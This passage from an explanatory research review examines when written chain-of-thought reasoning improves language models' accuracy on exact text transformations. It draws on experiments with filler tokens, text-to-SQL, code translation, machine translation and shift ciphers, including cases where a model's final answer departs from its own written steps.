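He and colleagues found evidence of such lookups when models give their final answers to mathematics problems. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy to the level of an empty chain, although the answer still appeared somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled texts. Apparently the models only needed to find an intact sentence that stated the answer. The experiment did not measure how much they had relied on earlier sentences while writing later ones.

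### Extra tokens as extra computation

The third explanation is that extra tokens help regardless of their content, because the model computes something at every position. Researchers test this with filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Filler gives the model more positions to work on in parallel, but a fixed dot carries no result back to the first layer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a transformer therefore stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial number of filler tokens, though the filler can let it solve more problems within that class.

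Pfau and colleagues mainly tested whether models could tell if any three items in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, (7,5), (2,2) and (1,3) add up to (10,10), which counts as (0,0). A model can check many combinations at once by using different dots for different pairs of items. The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on a mixture of written solutions and dots. On lists of 12 items, it scored 100% with dots. Models trained to answer directly scored 66%, close to chance, despite training for five times as many passes through the data. On a second task, which involved counting pairs after reversing a transformation applied to the numbers, the best scores were 95.1% with written steps, 93.6% with dots and 78.7% with neither.

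The models learned to use dots only under narrow conditions. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on lists of 14, the same as without dots. Training on written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either, because the models can't do such steps in parallel across the dots. Pfau and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

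Some larger models benefit from filler, such as dots or numbers, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 five solved examples containing filler, then a question followed by filler. In one task, the models had to recall a name and give one of its letters, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. The gains were larger on short systems of equations, from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

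Brauer and colleagues also read intermediate values from the models' internal states. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared across the filler in the order they normally form within a single pass. When models gave wrong answers for sums of two recalled facts, their internal states still contained both facts but not the total.

These gains are compatible with the limits on filler, because the equations needed only a short, fixed series of operations. On He and colleagues' lists of reorderings, Qwen3 models with filler stayed near chance at every length. Replacing finished chains of thought with filler lowered four reasoning models' accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 52 to 60 percentage points. Extra computation might therefore help with a transformation of a few short operations, but it does not replace written states when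 many operations depend on one another.

### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability p and a single error spoils the output, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to 50% at n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 7 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 87% | 13% | 34 |
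| 99% | 93% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A model that decodes each letter with 98% accuracy would usually decode a seven-letter word correctly but rarely a 100-letter message. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once accuracy per step is high, a small improvement makes much longer tasks feasible.

Direct answers compound errors too, since a 100-letter output needs 100 correct letters. A model that gets 95% of letters right when it answers directly would produce a perfect output only 0.6% of the time. If written steps raise this to 99.9% per letter, and copying each letter into the final output is also 99.9% reliable, the success rate becomes 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. But steps can reduce accuracy when the direct method is already nearly perfect. A model that gets 99.9% of letters right directly would produce a perfect output 90% of the time, and the same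 steps would lower that to 82%.

Checking and repair break the simple formula. Suppose a check catches a fraction c of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the model repeats each rejected step until it passes. The accuracy per step becomes

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

If p is 98% and c is 90%, p′ is about 99.8%, and all 100 steps succeed about 82% of the time instead of 13%. A program that recomputes every step catches all the errors. But the formula assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that changes the misspelling "JONH" to "John" may make the same change every time.

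Errors can also cluster. An error rate of 2% over 100 steps means two errors per input on average, but if every tenth input had 20 errors and the rest had none, 90% of the outputs would be perfect. The effect of an error also depends on the type of transformation. In a shift cipher, a wrong letter leaves the other letters intact, so the output fails exact match but stays close to correct by edit distance. In a list of swaps, one wrong state usually makes every later state wrong, unless the model goes back and corrects it.

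Accuracy per step does not always stay constant either. It nearly does with least-to-most prompting, whose scores imply 98.0% per join on four-word lists, 97.4% on eight and, as estimated earlier, 97% on twelve. It varies more for Qwen3-32B on He and colleagues' reorderings. The model scored 62% on four items, which would imply 38% on eight and 24% on twelve if every step were equally reliable, but it scored 29% and at most 7.5%. *LEAD* (2026) also reports that accuracy falls rapidly over long sequences of simple steps. It compared shortening the context with isolating each step, and found that isolation was the main source of reliable execution. Least-to-most prompting gave each join its own call to the model, which may be why its accuracy per join stayed nearly constant.

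## On which transformations does reasoning raise accuracy?

Experiments broadly agree with the theory that written reasoning helps most when a task involves a long computation. It makes little difference to accuracy on many transformations and lowers it on some. When a program can apply the rule, running it usually works better than reasoning in prose.

### Gains concentrate on symbolic tasks

The broadest baseline comes from Sprague and colleagues, who searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 1,218 experimental comparisons of chain-of-thought prompts with direct answering, spread across 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all the other categories, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count that difference as a success,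 because chain of thought uses more computation. A fair test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

The symbolic category is the closest of these to structured transformations. It covers tasks that a program can solve by manipulating symbols, such as sorting a list of words or tracking which side of a coin faces up after a series of flips. The 14.2-point average mixes two kinds of task, because sorting transforms the list, while the answer to the coin problem is only a fact about the final state.

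Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by up to 41.6 on the harder MATH, but barely changed scores on commonsense questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. This suggests that the gain depends on whether a question needs calculation, whatever its subject, although an equals sign is a crude marker of that. However, most of the datasets ask for a short answer or a choice from a list, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

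### Selecting text and answering questions about it

SyntaxBench, from October 2026, comes closer to testing exact text handling and uses newer models. Larni and colleagues gave eight open models six tasks with a single correct answer each. They ran two of the models with thinking mode both on and off. The scores below are exact-match rates with four demonstrations, averaged over English and random strings.

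| Task | Output | Qwen3.6-27B, off | Qwen3.6-27B, on | Gemma4-31B, off | Gemma4-31B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the characters in a string | Number | 98.0% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Decide whether a string contains a given letter | Yes or no | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Decide whether a string is a palindrome | Yes or no | 95.2% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Find the edit distance between two strings | Number | 32.8% | 29.8% | 37.5% | 39.5% |
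| Return the longest string in a list | Text | 97.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Return the text between two character positions | Text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Only the last two tasks are transformations, and they are simple because the model copies part of the input without rewriting it. The other four are questions about strings. SyntaxBench has no encoding or decoding tasks, so evidence on ciphers has to come from other experiments.

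Thinking mode made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. For Qwen3.6-27B, it lowered accuracy on palindromes when the prompt included demonstrations. The model recognised 77% of true palindromes with thinking on and 91% with it off, and almost never accepted a false one in either mode. Without demonstrations, thinking raised accuracy on the same task from 91.9% to 95.5%. Larni and colleagues suggest that the reasoning trace interferes with a decision the model can already make, but that doesn't explain why thinking helps when the demonstrations are removed.

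Reasoning seems to have more room to help with character counting, since accuracy fell less on words of many tokens when thinking mode was on. But three models ran only without thinking and two only with it, so that gap may partly reflect differences between the models. The comparison for DeepSeek-R1-32B is even less reliable. It scored 99.8% on finding the longest string with thinking "on" and 43.25% with it "off", but the "off" setting only stopped the software from recording the trace separately, so the model could still reason.

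Every model did poorly at extracting text by position, which an ordinary program can do with one expression. The best, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 6.75% with four demonstrations. Models had to find, for example, everything from character 1,204 to character 1,231, in English documents that averaged 2,128 characters and random ones that averaged 3,593. Writing out each character with its number would take at least two tokens per character, or more than 7,000 for an average random document. Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, so a model using this method would have had little room to finish.

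All eight models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, and none was a closed commercial model, so their scores don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### Database queries

Text-to-SQL turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. It is less constrained than a structured transformation because many queries can return the right rows. Benchmarks therefore run the model's query and compare the result with a reference query's result.

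Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, isolated the effect of reasoning by training three versions of the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. One always wrote the SQL query directly, one always reasoned first, and one chose whether to reason. To train the third, they sampled 16 direct answers to each training question and marked the question as needing no reasoning only if all 16 were correct. They tested the models on Spider, which has 1,034 questions of varied difficulty, and BIRD, which has 1,534 more realistic ones.

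| Version | Spider, one answer | Spider, vote of eight | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 83.8% | 84.2% | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| Always reasons first | 84.6% | 87.1% | 56.9% | 59.8% |
| Chooses | 85.3% | 86.7% | 57.2% | 60.2% |

When the model gave a single answer, reasoning made no difference on BIRD and added less than one point on Spider, which is close to the variation between runs. It added two to three points when the model wrote eight queries and a vote picked the most common result. Jang and colleagues attribute this larger gain to more varied answers, since direct answers resemble one another and a vote among them corrects little. On Spider, reasoning also raised the average output from 35 tokens to 236 and the average time per question from 80 to 455 milliseconds.

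A poor score for reasoning can also come from the training method rather than from reasoning itself. A second round of training, which taught the models to prefer some answers over others, cut the always-reasoning version's single-answer score on Spider to 69.1%, while the direct version improved slightly.

Smaller models seem to gain more. *Think2SQL* (2025) trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models with and without reasoning in the training examples. Reasoning raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 42.7% to 46.0%, and from 22.4% to 30.1% on the hardest questions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.6% before this training, 44.3% after training on direct answers, and 49.4% after training with reasoning. More than half of the difference between the two trained versions therefore reflects the accuracy lost by training on direct answers. *STaR-SQL* (2025) reports that reasoning added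 6.4% on Spider compared with predicting only the final query.

### Translating between programming languages

In code translation, too, the output must behave correctly but need not match an exact text. Studies often compare a reasoning model with a different model that answers directly. In a preliminary test in *EffiReasonTrans* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 translated 92% of programs correctly and DeepSeek-V3 86%, but R1 had 540% more delay. The two models were trained differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole six-point gap. R1's lead also varies with the task. On translation between data-science libraries, it led V3 by only 1.2 points overall and trailed by 5.0 on deep-learning code (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *ORCA*).

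A cleaner test keeps the model the same and adds a written intermediate step. In *Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked five models to describe a program in pseudocode, an informal outline of its logic, and then write the translation from that outline. The 9,690 tasks covered solutions to 323 programming problems in six languages, each translated into the other five.

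One of the paper's examples shows how a pseudocode outline can help. A short C++ program takes the base-2 logarithm of n, adds 1 and drops the fraction to find how many binary digits n has. It then returns the number whose binary form is that many 1s. In its direct translation into Rust, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rounded the logarithm up and left out the added 1. The two versions differ only when n is a power of two. For n = 8, the original finds four digits and returns 15, while the translation finds three and returns 7. The pseudocode gave the purpose of the calculation, which was to find the number of bits needed to represent n. Working from that, the model used a suitable Rust function and got the right answer.

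Chen and colleagues recommend using pseudocode alongside direct translation. They combined the candidate translations from both methods and used tests to select a correct one, which is practical because the original program supplies the expected outputs. Accuracy rose by 4.10% on easy problems, 7.44% on medium ones and 13.76% on hard ones compared with direct translation alone. These gains show that the two methods fail on different programs, but not that pseudocode is better on its own. Incorrect or incomplete pseudocode also caused errors.

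In the *ORCA* experiments, asking a model to infer the purpose of the source code and then translate it using that description also raised success, by an average of 4.80 percentage points on 1,600 short tasks and 5.33 on 200 whole projects. The short tasks left plenty of room for improvement, since Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the full test but no longer a current one, solved 56.9% of them without the extra step.

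A written description can lower accuracy when the baseline is stronger. In *Beyond Source Code*, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 300 C programs into Rust. The model worked from the source code, an English specification it had written, or both. After a failed attempt, it received an error report and could try again.

| Material | Correct at first attempt | Correct by third attempt |
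|---|---|---|
| Source code | 275 of 300 | 291 of 300 |
| Specification | 216 of 300 | 259 of 300 |
| Both | 266 of 300 | 288 of 300 |

Giving the model the code and the specification together is the closest to a chain of thought, since the model can still see its input while it uses the intermediate text. This did slightly worse than giving it the code alone. The specification alone did much worse because it left out details that affected the result. For example, one program computed cube roots by repeated approximation, starting from half the input. The specification mentioned only an "iterative method", so the model started from 1 and the translation failed.

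Tadesse and colleagues then tested each specification by having the model rebuild the C program from it, and revised those that failed. With the revised specifications alone, 286 translations were correct by the third attempt. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the same tests guided the revisions and scored the translations. Even so, the model got 296 right in that round from source code alone. The specifications did improve the style of the Rust code, reducing the number of "unsafe" blocks, where some of the language's memory checks don't apply, from 82 to 14.

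In a structured transformation, the output's accuracy matters more than its style, which is another reason to write out the full record after each rule instead of describing it.

### Sentences in other languages and in logic

Translation between human languages has no single correct output, but it shows how reasoning affects a task that involves little explicit calculation. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues (2026) tested four models with and without reasoning on translation from English into nine languages. An automatic metric scored the translations out of 100.

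| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Command-A-Reasoning | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.4 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9 | 78.6 |

Reasoning lowered the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language, all except Claude 4 Opus translating into Farsi. Most of the differences were small, and an automatic metric can miss things that a human reader would notice. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (2025) found about the same quality with and without thinking tokens, with thinking scoring slightly higher on one metric and slightly lower on another. These results suggest that ordinary reasoning doesn't help translation and that any harm is usually slight.

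One possible reason is that the models' traces were little more than first drafts of the output. Rajaee and colleagues found that the models split the text into segments, translated them in order and rarely went back. They then trained a model on traces that followed a definite procedure: a rough draft, a revision for accuracy, another for fluency and a final version. This improved its translations significantly. Selecting the training examples was an important part of the method, because fewer than 10% of 320,000 drafts had improved substantially during revision. They kept only about 28,000 that had.

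Translation from English into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every dog is an animal", is closer to a structured transformation. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), turning thinking on did not change the average accuracy of two Qwen3 models at writing formulas, but it helped the larger model rank candidate formulas by up to 6 points. The extra text may have been more useful for ranking because comparing several candidates involves more checking than writing one formula.

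### Carrying out the rule with a program

If written steps help mainly with calculation, software that calculates reliably should help more. Sprague and colleagues tested this by separating planning from execution. A model first turned each question into a formal plan, written as a Python program for mathematics problems and as a set of formulas for logic problems. They then compared three ways to execute the plan: the model answered immediately, the model worked through the plan step by step, or external software solved it.

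For many models and datasets, most of the gain from chain of thought appeared only when the model wrote out the execution of its plan, rather than answering immediately after planning. Using external software to execute the plan raised accuracy further in most settings, even though a plan the software could not read counted as a wrong answer or, on multiple-choice questions, a random guess. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

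Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that having models write their reasoning as code instead of prose made practically no difference to accuracy unless a Python interpreter ran the code. Their paper, *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, tested six models on 1,113 problems, including arithmetic, sorting, string and graph tasks. The models solved 17.2% of the problems when they reasoned in prose, and 17.4% when they wrote a Python program and worked out its result themselves. When the interpreter ran the same programs, accuracy rose to 48.8%.

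The advantage of execution has two parts. Let q be the probability that running the program gives the right answer, e the probability that the model makes a mistake when it simulates such a program, and r the probability that the model gets the right answer although running its program would not. Then

accuracy with execution − accuracy with simulation = q·e − (1 − q)·r.

In the experiment, the first term was 33.08 percentage points and the second was 1.61, and the difference is the observed gap of 31.47. The models often produced wrong output when the program was correct, and seldom produced correct output when it was wrong.

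The absolute scores need some caution because even executed code scored 0% on a group of tasks that included sorting and scheduling, which ordinary programs solve easily. How the benchmark poses these tasks or expects answers may be partly responsible. The gap was also smaller for newer models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% by simulating code and 54.0% by running it.

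For Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding figures were 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but they are based on 330, 158 and 138 responses, apparently because the percentages leave out responses that the scoring software could not read. Prose gave 174 right answers and executed code gave 107, so it is hard to say which method worked better for that model.

For the three rules of the earlier record, a short program is enough:

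```
names, date = record.split("; ")
surname, given = names.split(", ")
day, month, year = date.split("/")
output = (f"{given.capitalize()} {surname.capitalize()}; "
          f"{year}-{int(month):02d}-{int(day):02d}")
```

A program can turn "smith, JOHN; 3/7/2026" into "John Smith; 2026-07-03" and treat every later record the same way. A model that reasons through ten thousand records can make a new mistake on each one, and its tokens cost money each time. The program costs almost nothing to rerun, and a person can read and test it before using it.

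But a faulty program repeats its mistake on every record that triggers it, often without warning. Of the failed programs that Tong and colleagues examined, 70.4% ran to the end and returned a wrong answer. The rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time. The program above stops with an error if a record has no comma between the names, but if the year has only two digits, it turns "3/7/26" into "26-07-03" without reporting an error. Testing it on a few dozen varied records with known outputs would probably reveal this problem.

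### Rules that need judgement

A program is the better choice for tasks whose rule refers only to characters, positions, fixed fields or a complete lookup table. These tasks include shift ciphers, case changes, sorting, most format conversions and extraction by position. Larni and colleagues also recommend ordinary library functions for edit distance and extraction. Reasoning in prose is still useful when the model cannot run code, or when writing and testing a program would take longer than checking a few outputs.

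Some instructions look just as exact but depend on meaning. A program can easily replace every "shall" with "must", but to replace it only where it imposes a duty, the program would have to distinguish "The tenant shall pay on the 1st" from "This agreement shall begin on 1 May". Readers might disagree about some clauses, and then the rule doesn't determine a single correct output. If records come from several countries, code can't tell from position alone which part of "Garcia Lopez Ana" is the surname. When the user supplies only examples, someone has to infer the rule before anyone can code it.

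In such cases, it often makes sense to divide the work between a program and the model. The program can number every "shall" in a contract, the model can decide which ones express duties and give its reasons, and the program can then replace only those words. The model may still misjudge a clause, but it cannot alter the rest of the text because it never rewrites the contract.

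## What do shift-cipher experiments reveal about the written steps?

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet and starts again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, "FDW" decodes to "CAT", because F moves back to C, D to A and W to T. Researchers give language models this task because a program can check each letter separately, and because they can independently vary the task's difficulty, its familiarity and the likelihood of its answer.

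Difficulty depends on the size of the shift, since counting back twelve places leaves more room for mistakes than counting back one. Familiarity depends on how often people use that shift. A shift of 13, which people use to hide spoilers on online forums, appears over 100 times as often in web text as a shift of 12, though the two are about equally hard. The likelihood of the answer depends on the message. The rule works the same way for "mariner" and "xcbrouw", but a language model has learned to assign a much higher probability to "mariner".

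### Familiar shifts and likely sentences

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 shifts. In their main prompt, they named the shift, gave one short example and asked for the decoded text of a news sentence, without intermediate steps. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at shift 1, 76% at shift 3 and at least 50% at shift 13, the three most common shifts in web text. It scored below 3% at every other shift, including 2% at shift 2. A system that had learned to count through the alphabet would be unlikely to succeed at shifts 1 and 3 but fail at shift 2.

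Accuracy also depended on how likely the message was. At shift 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, but only 13% after the researchers replaced some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order. In another test, they changed a single word per sentence. One correct output contained the phrase "of their owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". On these altered sentences, both models produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

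At shift 10, GPT-4's outputs were an average of 68.4 edits away from the right answer, compared with 3.4 at shift 13. Some had nothing to do with the input. For example, the model wrote the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech in place of a sentence about a university professor.

McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and

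p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the cipher text. In a shift cipher, it should be zero for every output except the correct one, so the second factor, the output's general likelihood, should make no difference. But a model's estimate of the fit is imperfect. If "owl" and "own" both appear to fit, the model outputs the more likely word. If the model can barely decode the shift, it rates every sentence as about equally poor a fit and outputs whatever text is most likely in general, such as a famous quotation. The researchers claim only that models' behaviour follows this pattern, not that models compute the two factors separately.

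In a smaller experiment, prompts that asked for steps raised decoding accuracy substantially, but accuracy still peaked at shift 13 and was still higher for likely sentences. The same prompts seemed to lower accuracy at encoding, where the correct output is gibberish. A later journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covered five models. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests it used a more general method, but its accuracy also peaked at 13.

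### Four prompts for the same cipher

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied the written steps themselves in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They built seven-letter strings by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter one, so that tokenization would not favour some strings over others. They then used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how likely each string was as a word, and sorted the strings into five bins by likelihood. The top bin contained words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the bottom bin contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw" and "jsxrouw".

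The main test ran GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 strings from each bin at each of the 25 shifts, with one demonstration in each prompt. The table shows how the four kinds of prompt would treat "FDW" with a shift of 3, where A is 0 and Z is 25.

| Prompt | Written steps | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | CAT |
| Letter by letter | F → C, D → A, W → T | CAT |
| With arithmetic | F is 5, 5 − 3 = 2, 2 is C, and so on | CAT |
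| Same task in numbers | 5 − 3 = 2, 3 − 3 = 0, 22 − 3 = 19 | 2, 0, 19 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. Letter-by-letter steps raised its average accuracy to 32%. The arithmetic prompt, which also listed the position of every letter, raised it further, but accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13. When the whole task was in numbers, GPT-4 was almost perfect.

GPT-4 could therefore do the calculation reliably. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it was not strictly following the rule in its letter steps, because strict rule-following would have scored 100% on letters too. However, the number version removes both the need to convert between letters and positions and any interference from familiar words.

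A 2023 result suggests that conversion is only part of the problem. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt with worked steps and asked it to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard, but it encoded no sentence correctly. When the prompt listed what every letter should become, accuracy rose only to 12%, with a median of four edits between the output and the correct text.

The likelihood of the answer strongly affected accuracy even when GPT-4 wrote out its steps. With letter-by-letter prompting at shift 13, its accuracy was 70% on the most likely words and 26% on the least likely strings.

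### Probability, memorization and noise

Each explanation of the written steps predicts a different pattern of accuracy. If GPT-4 followed the rule exactly, it would score 100% at every shift. If it followed the rule but sometimes slipped, accuracy would fall as the number of places to count increased. Memorized examples would help most at shift 13, and a preference for likely text would help with common words at every shift. GPT-4 showed all but the first of these patterns. Accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards shift 25. The recovery makes sense because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one.

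Prabhakar and colleagues tested these patterns with a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how several variables affect the chance of a correct answer. If P is that chance and n is the shift, their model has the form

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁ ln p(input) + b₂ ln p(output) + b₃ freq(n) + b₄ n + b₅ min(n, 26 − n).

The p(output) term represents the preference for likely text, and freq(n), the frequency of the shift in web text, represents memorization. The last term, the fewest places the model has to count in either direction, represents noise. All the terms except the likelihood of the input had statistically significant effects (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Shift 13 helps separate memorization from noise because it is both the most common shift and the one with the longest count.

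Such small p-values show that the effects are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the effects are, and a regression cannot show what happened inside the model. The individual letters are more direct evidence of noise. At shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4's wrong letters clustered at the position it would reach by counting in the wrong direction. For example, a model can decode a shift of 20 by moving each letter back 20 places or forward 6, but GPT-4 sometimes moved letters back 6.

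Random choice between tokens added further errors. At a temperature of 0, where the model always chooses the most probable token, GPT-4 scored 30.0% at shift 13. At a temperature of 1, where it can also choose less probable tokens, the reported score was 0.33%.

### When the answer departs from the steps

Each step produces one letter, so a program can join the letters and check directly whether they match GPT-4's final answer. Prabhakar and colleagues report counts for two shifts, with 100 strings in each row. "Steps right" means all seven letters were correct.

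| Shift and type of string | Both right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, likely | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, unlikely | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, likely | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, unlikely | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At shift 4 with likely words, GPT-4 gave 53 correct answers but only 26 correct chains of steps. For 34 of the correct answers, the steps contained at least one wrong letter.

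With unlikely strings at the same shift, the steps were almost as good, with 21 correct chains, but only eight answers were right. GPT-4 gave wrong answers after 14 of the correct chains and a right answer after only one of the 79 wrong ones. At shift 13, it wrote 16 correct chains for each type of string, yet gave 70 right answers for likely words and 26 for unlikely ones. The likelihood of the string therefore made little difference to the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps, and nearly all of its effect came when the model combined those letters into an answer.

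GPT-4 seems to have had a second way to reach the answer when the shift was familiar. After writing wrong steps, it still decoded 19 unlikely strings correctly at shift 13, but only one at shift 4. A preference for real words can't explain the 19 correct outputs, because most of them were nonsense. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at shift 13 the model can weigh its written steps against a direct, memorized mapping from input to output.

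GPT-4's familiarity with shift 13 apparently also helped it get the individual letters in its steps right. At shift 4, shifting seven letters takes 28 one-place moves, and GPT-4 wrote 26 correct chains out of 100. If every move were equally reliable, that would imply about 95% accuracy per move. All 91 moves at shift 13 would then succeed only about 1% of the time, but GPT-4 wrote 16 correct chains out of 100. This estimate is rough because the model may not count one place at a time.

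According to the paper's text, joining the written letters generally gives higher accuracy than GPT-4's final answers, and the gap is larger for unlikely strings. In the table, however, the joined letters score higher only for unlikely strings at shift 4, by 21 to 8. The final answers score higher in the other three rows, by 53 to 26, 70 to 16 and 26 to 16. The text and table can be compatible, because the general statement covers many shifts and the table covers only two, one of which, shift 13, is unusually familiar. But that familiarity does not explain why the final answers also score higher for likely words at shift 4.

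When the correct output doesn't look like ordinary text, as with part numbers or unusual surnames, a program that joins the letters written in the steps may recover outputs that the model altered in its last line. With common words, the same program could discard many useful corrections. At shift 4, it would have raised accuracy on unlikely strings from 8% to 21% and lowered it on likely words from 53% to 26%.

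### Hiding the letters and corrupting the example

Given the mismatches, the written letters might be unnecessary, and GPT-4 might benefit only from having more text in which to compute. Prabhakar and colleagues tested this by keeping the step-by-step format but replacing each decoded letter with an asterisk. For "FDW", the steps would read F → \*, D → \*, W → \*, followed by the final answer. One version of the prompt demonstrated only the steps with asterisks. Another showed the complete steps first, then repeated them with asterisks, and included an instruction to think of each letter without writing it.

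Both versions removed the gain, leaving accuracy similar to that of the standard prompt. Many outputs were words related to the prompt's subject, such as "encryption", "decoded" and "Javascript". The gain evidently depended on writing out the letters, though this does not show how GPT-4 used them. The asterisks did not help GPT-4, but filler has since helped some larger models on short problems, so the result may not hold for every model.

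Errors in the demonstration did much less harm. In one test, Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the decoded letters in the example with random ones. In another, the prompt described a shift of 13 while the example used 14. In both tests, GPT-4 performed about as well as it did with a correct example. The model apparently used the demonstration for the layout of the steps and took the rule from the description or from what it already knew about the cipher. GPT-4 still wrote informative letters in its own steps when the example's letters were wrong, but the asterisks prevented it from doing so.

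### Why a model can need its steps and still overrule them

These results are consistent with each other if the model bases its final answer on both the evidence in the steps and the likelihood of each possible word. In an example from the paper, the steps give S, T, A and Z. The right answer might be "STAZ", or the last step might be wrong and the word might be "STAY".

Suppose that each written letter is right 80% of the time, close to the rate the table implies, and that an error is equally likely to produce any of the other 25 letters. The chance of writing Z is then 0.8 if the true letter is Z and 0.2 / 25, or 0.008, if it is Y. A written Z is therefore 100 times as likely if the answer is "STAZ" as if it is "STAY". If "STAY" is more than 100 times as likely as "STAZ" to occur as a word, a system that combines the written steps with word likelihood will still answer "STAY".

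The steps are essential here because they narrow the possibilities to a few similar strings. When asterisks replace them, the written text no longer makes "STAY" a more likely answer than "Instagram". At 80% accuracy per letter, a seven-letter chain contains 1.4 errors on average, which often leaves enough correct letters to identify a common word. If the right answer is nonsense, the model can't correct errors this way, and its bias towards real words can produce a wrong answer even when the steps are correct.

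Changing the steps can therefore change the answers overall, even though the model sometimes gives an answer that departs from its steps. A test that removes all the letters measures how much the model depends on them on average, but doesn't show whether a particular answer followed from the letters above it.

### Do reasoning models still favour likely answers?

The reasoning model o1-preview did much better than GPT-4 had in experiments from 2023 and 2024, but it was also more accurate when the correct output was more likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones.

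On the most likely sentences, o1-preview decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well, although it used far more tokens for 12, the rarer shift. On less likely sentences, it was more accurate with a shift of 13. A test that used only the most likely sentences would have missed this difference in accuracy. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model might favour likely text while writing its reasoning trace, or while choosing between possible answers. They could not tell which, because OpenAI disclosed only the length of the trace.

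*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a case in which GPT-4o, a model without a built-in thinking mode, wrote correct steps but gave a wrong final answer. With a shift of 3, "udnler coptzh" decodes to "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o answered "ranker zlmqwe", changing the first nonsense word into an English one. Writing out steps still helped overall. At shift 12, GPT-4o decoded 36% of natural texts exactly when it could reply freely, and 11% when the prompt told it to output only the text.

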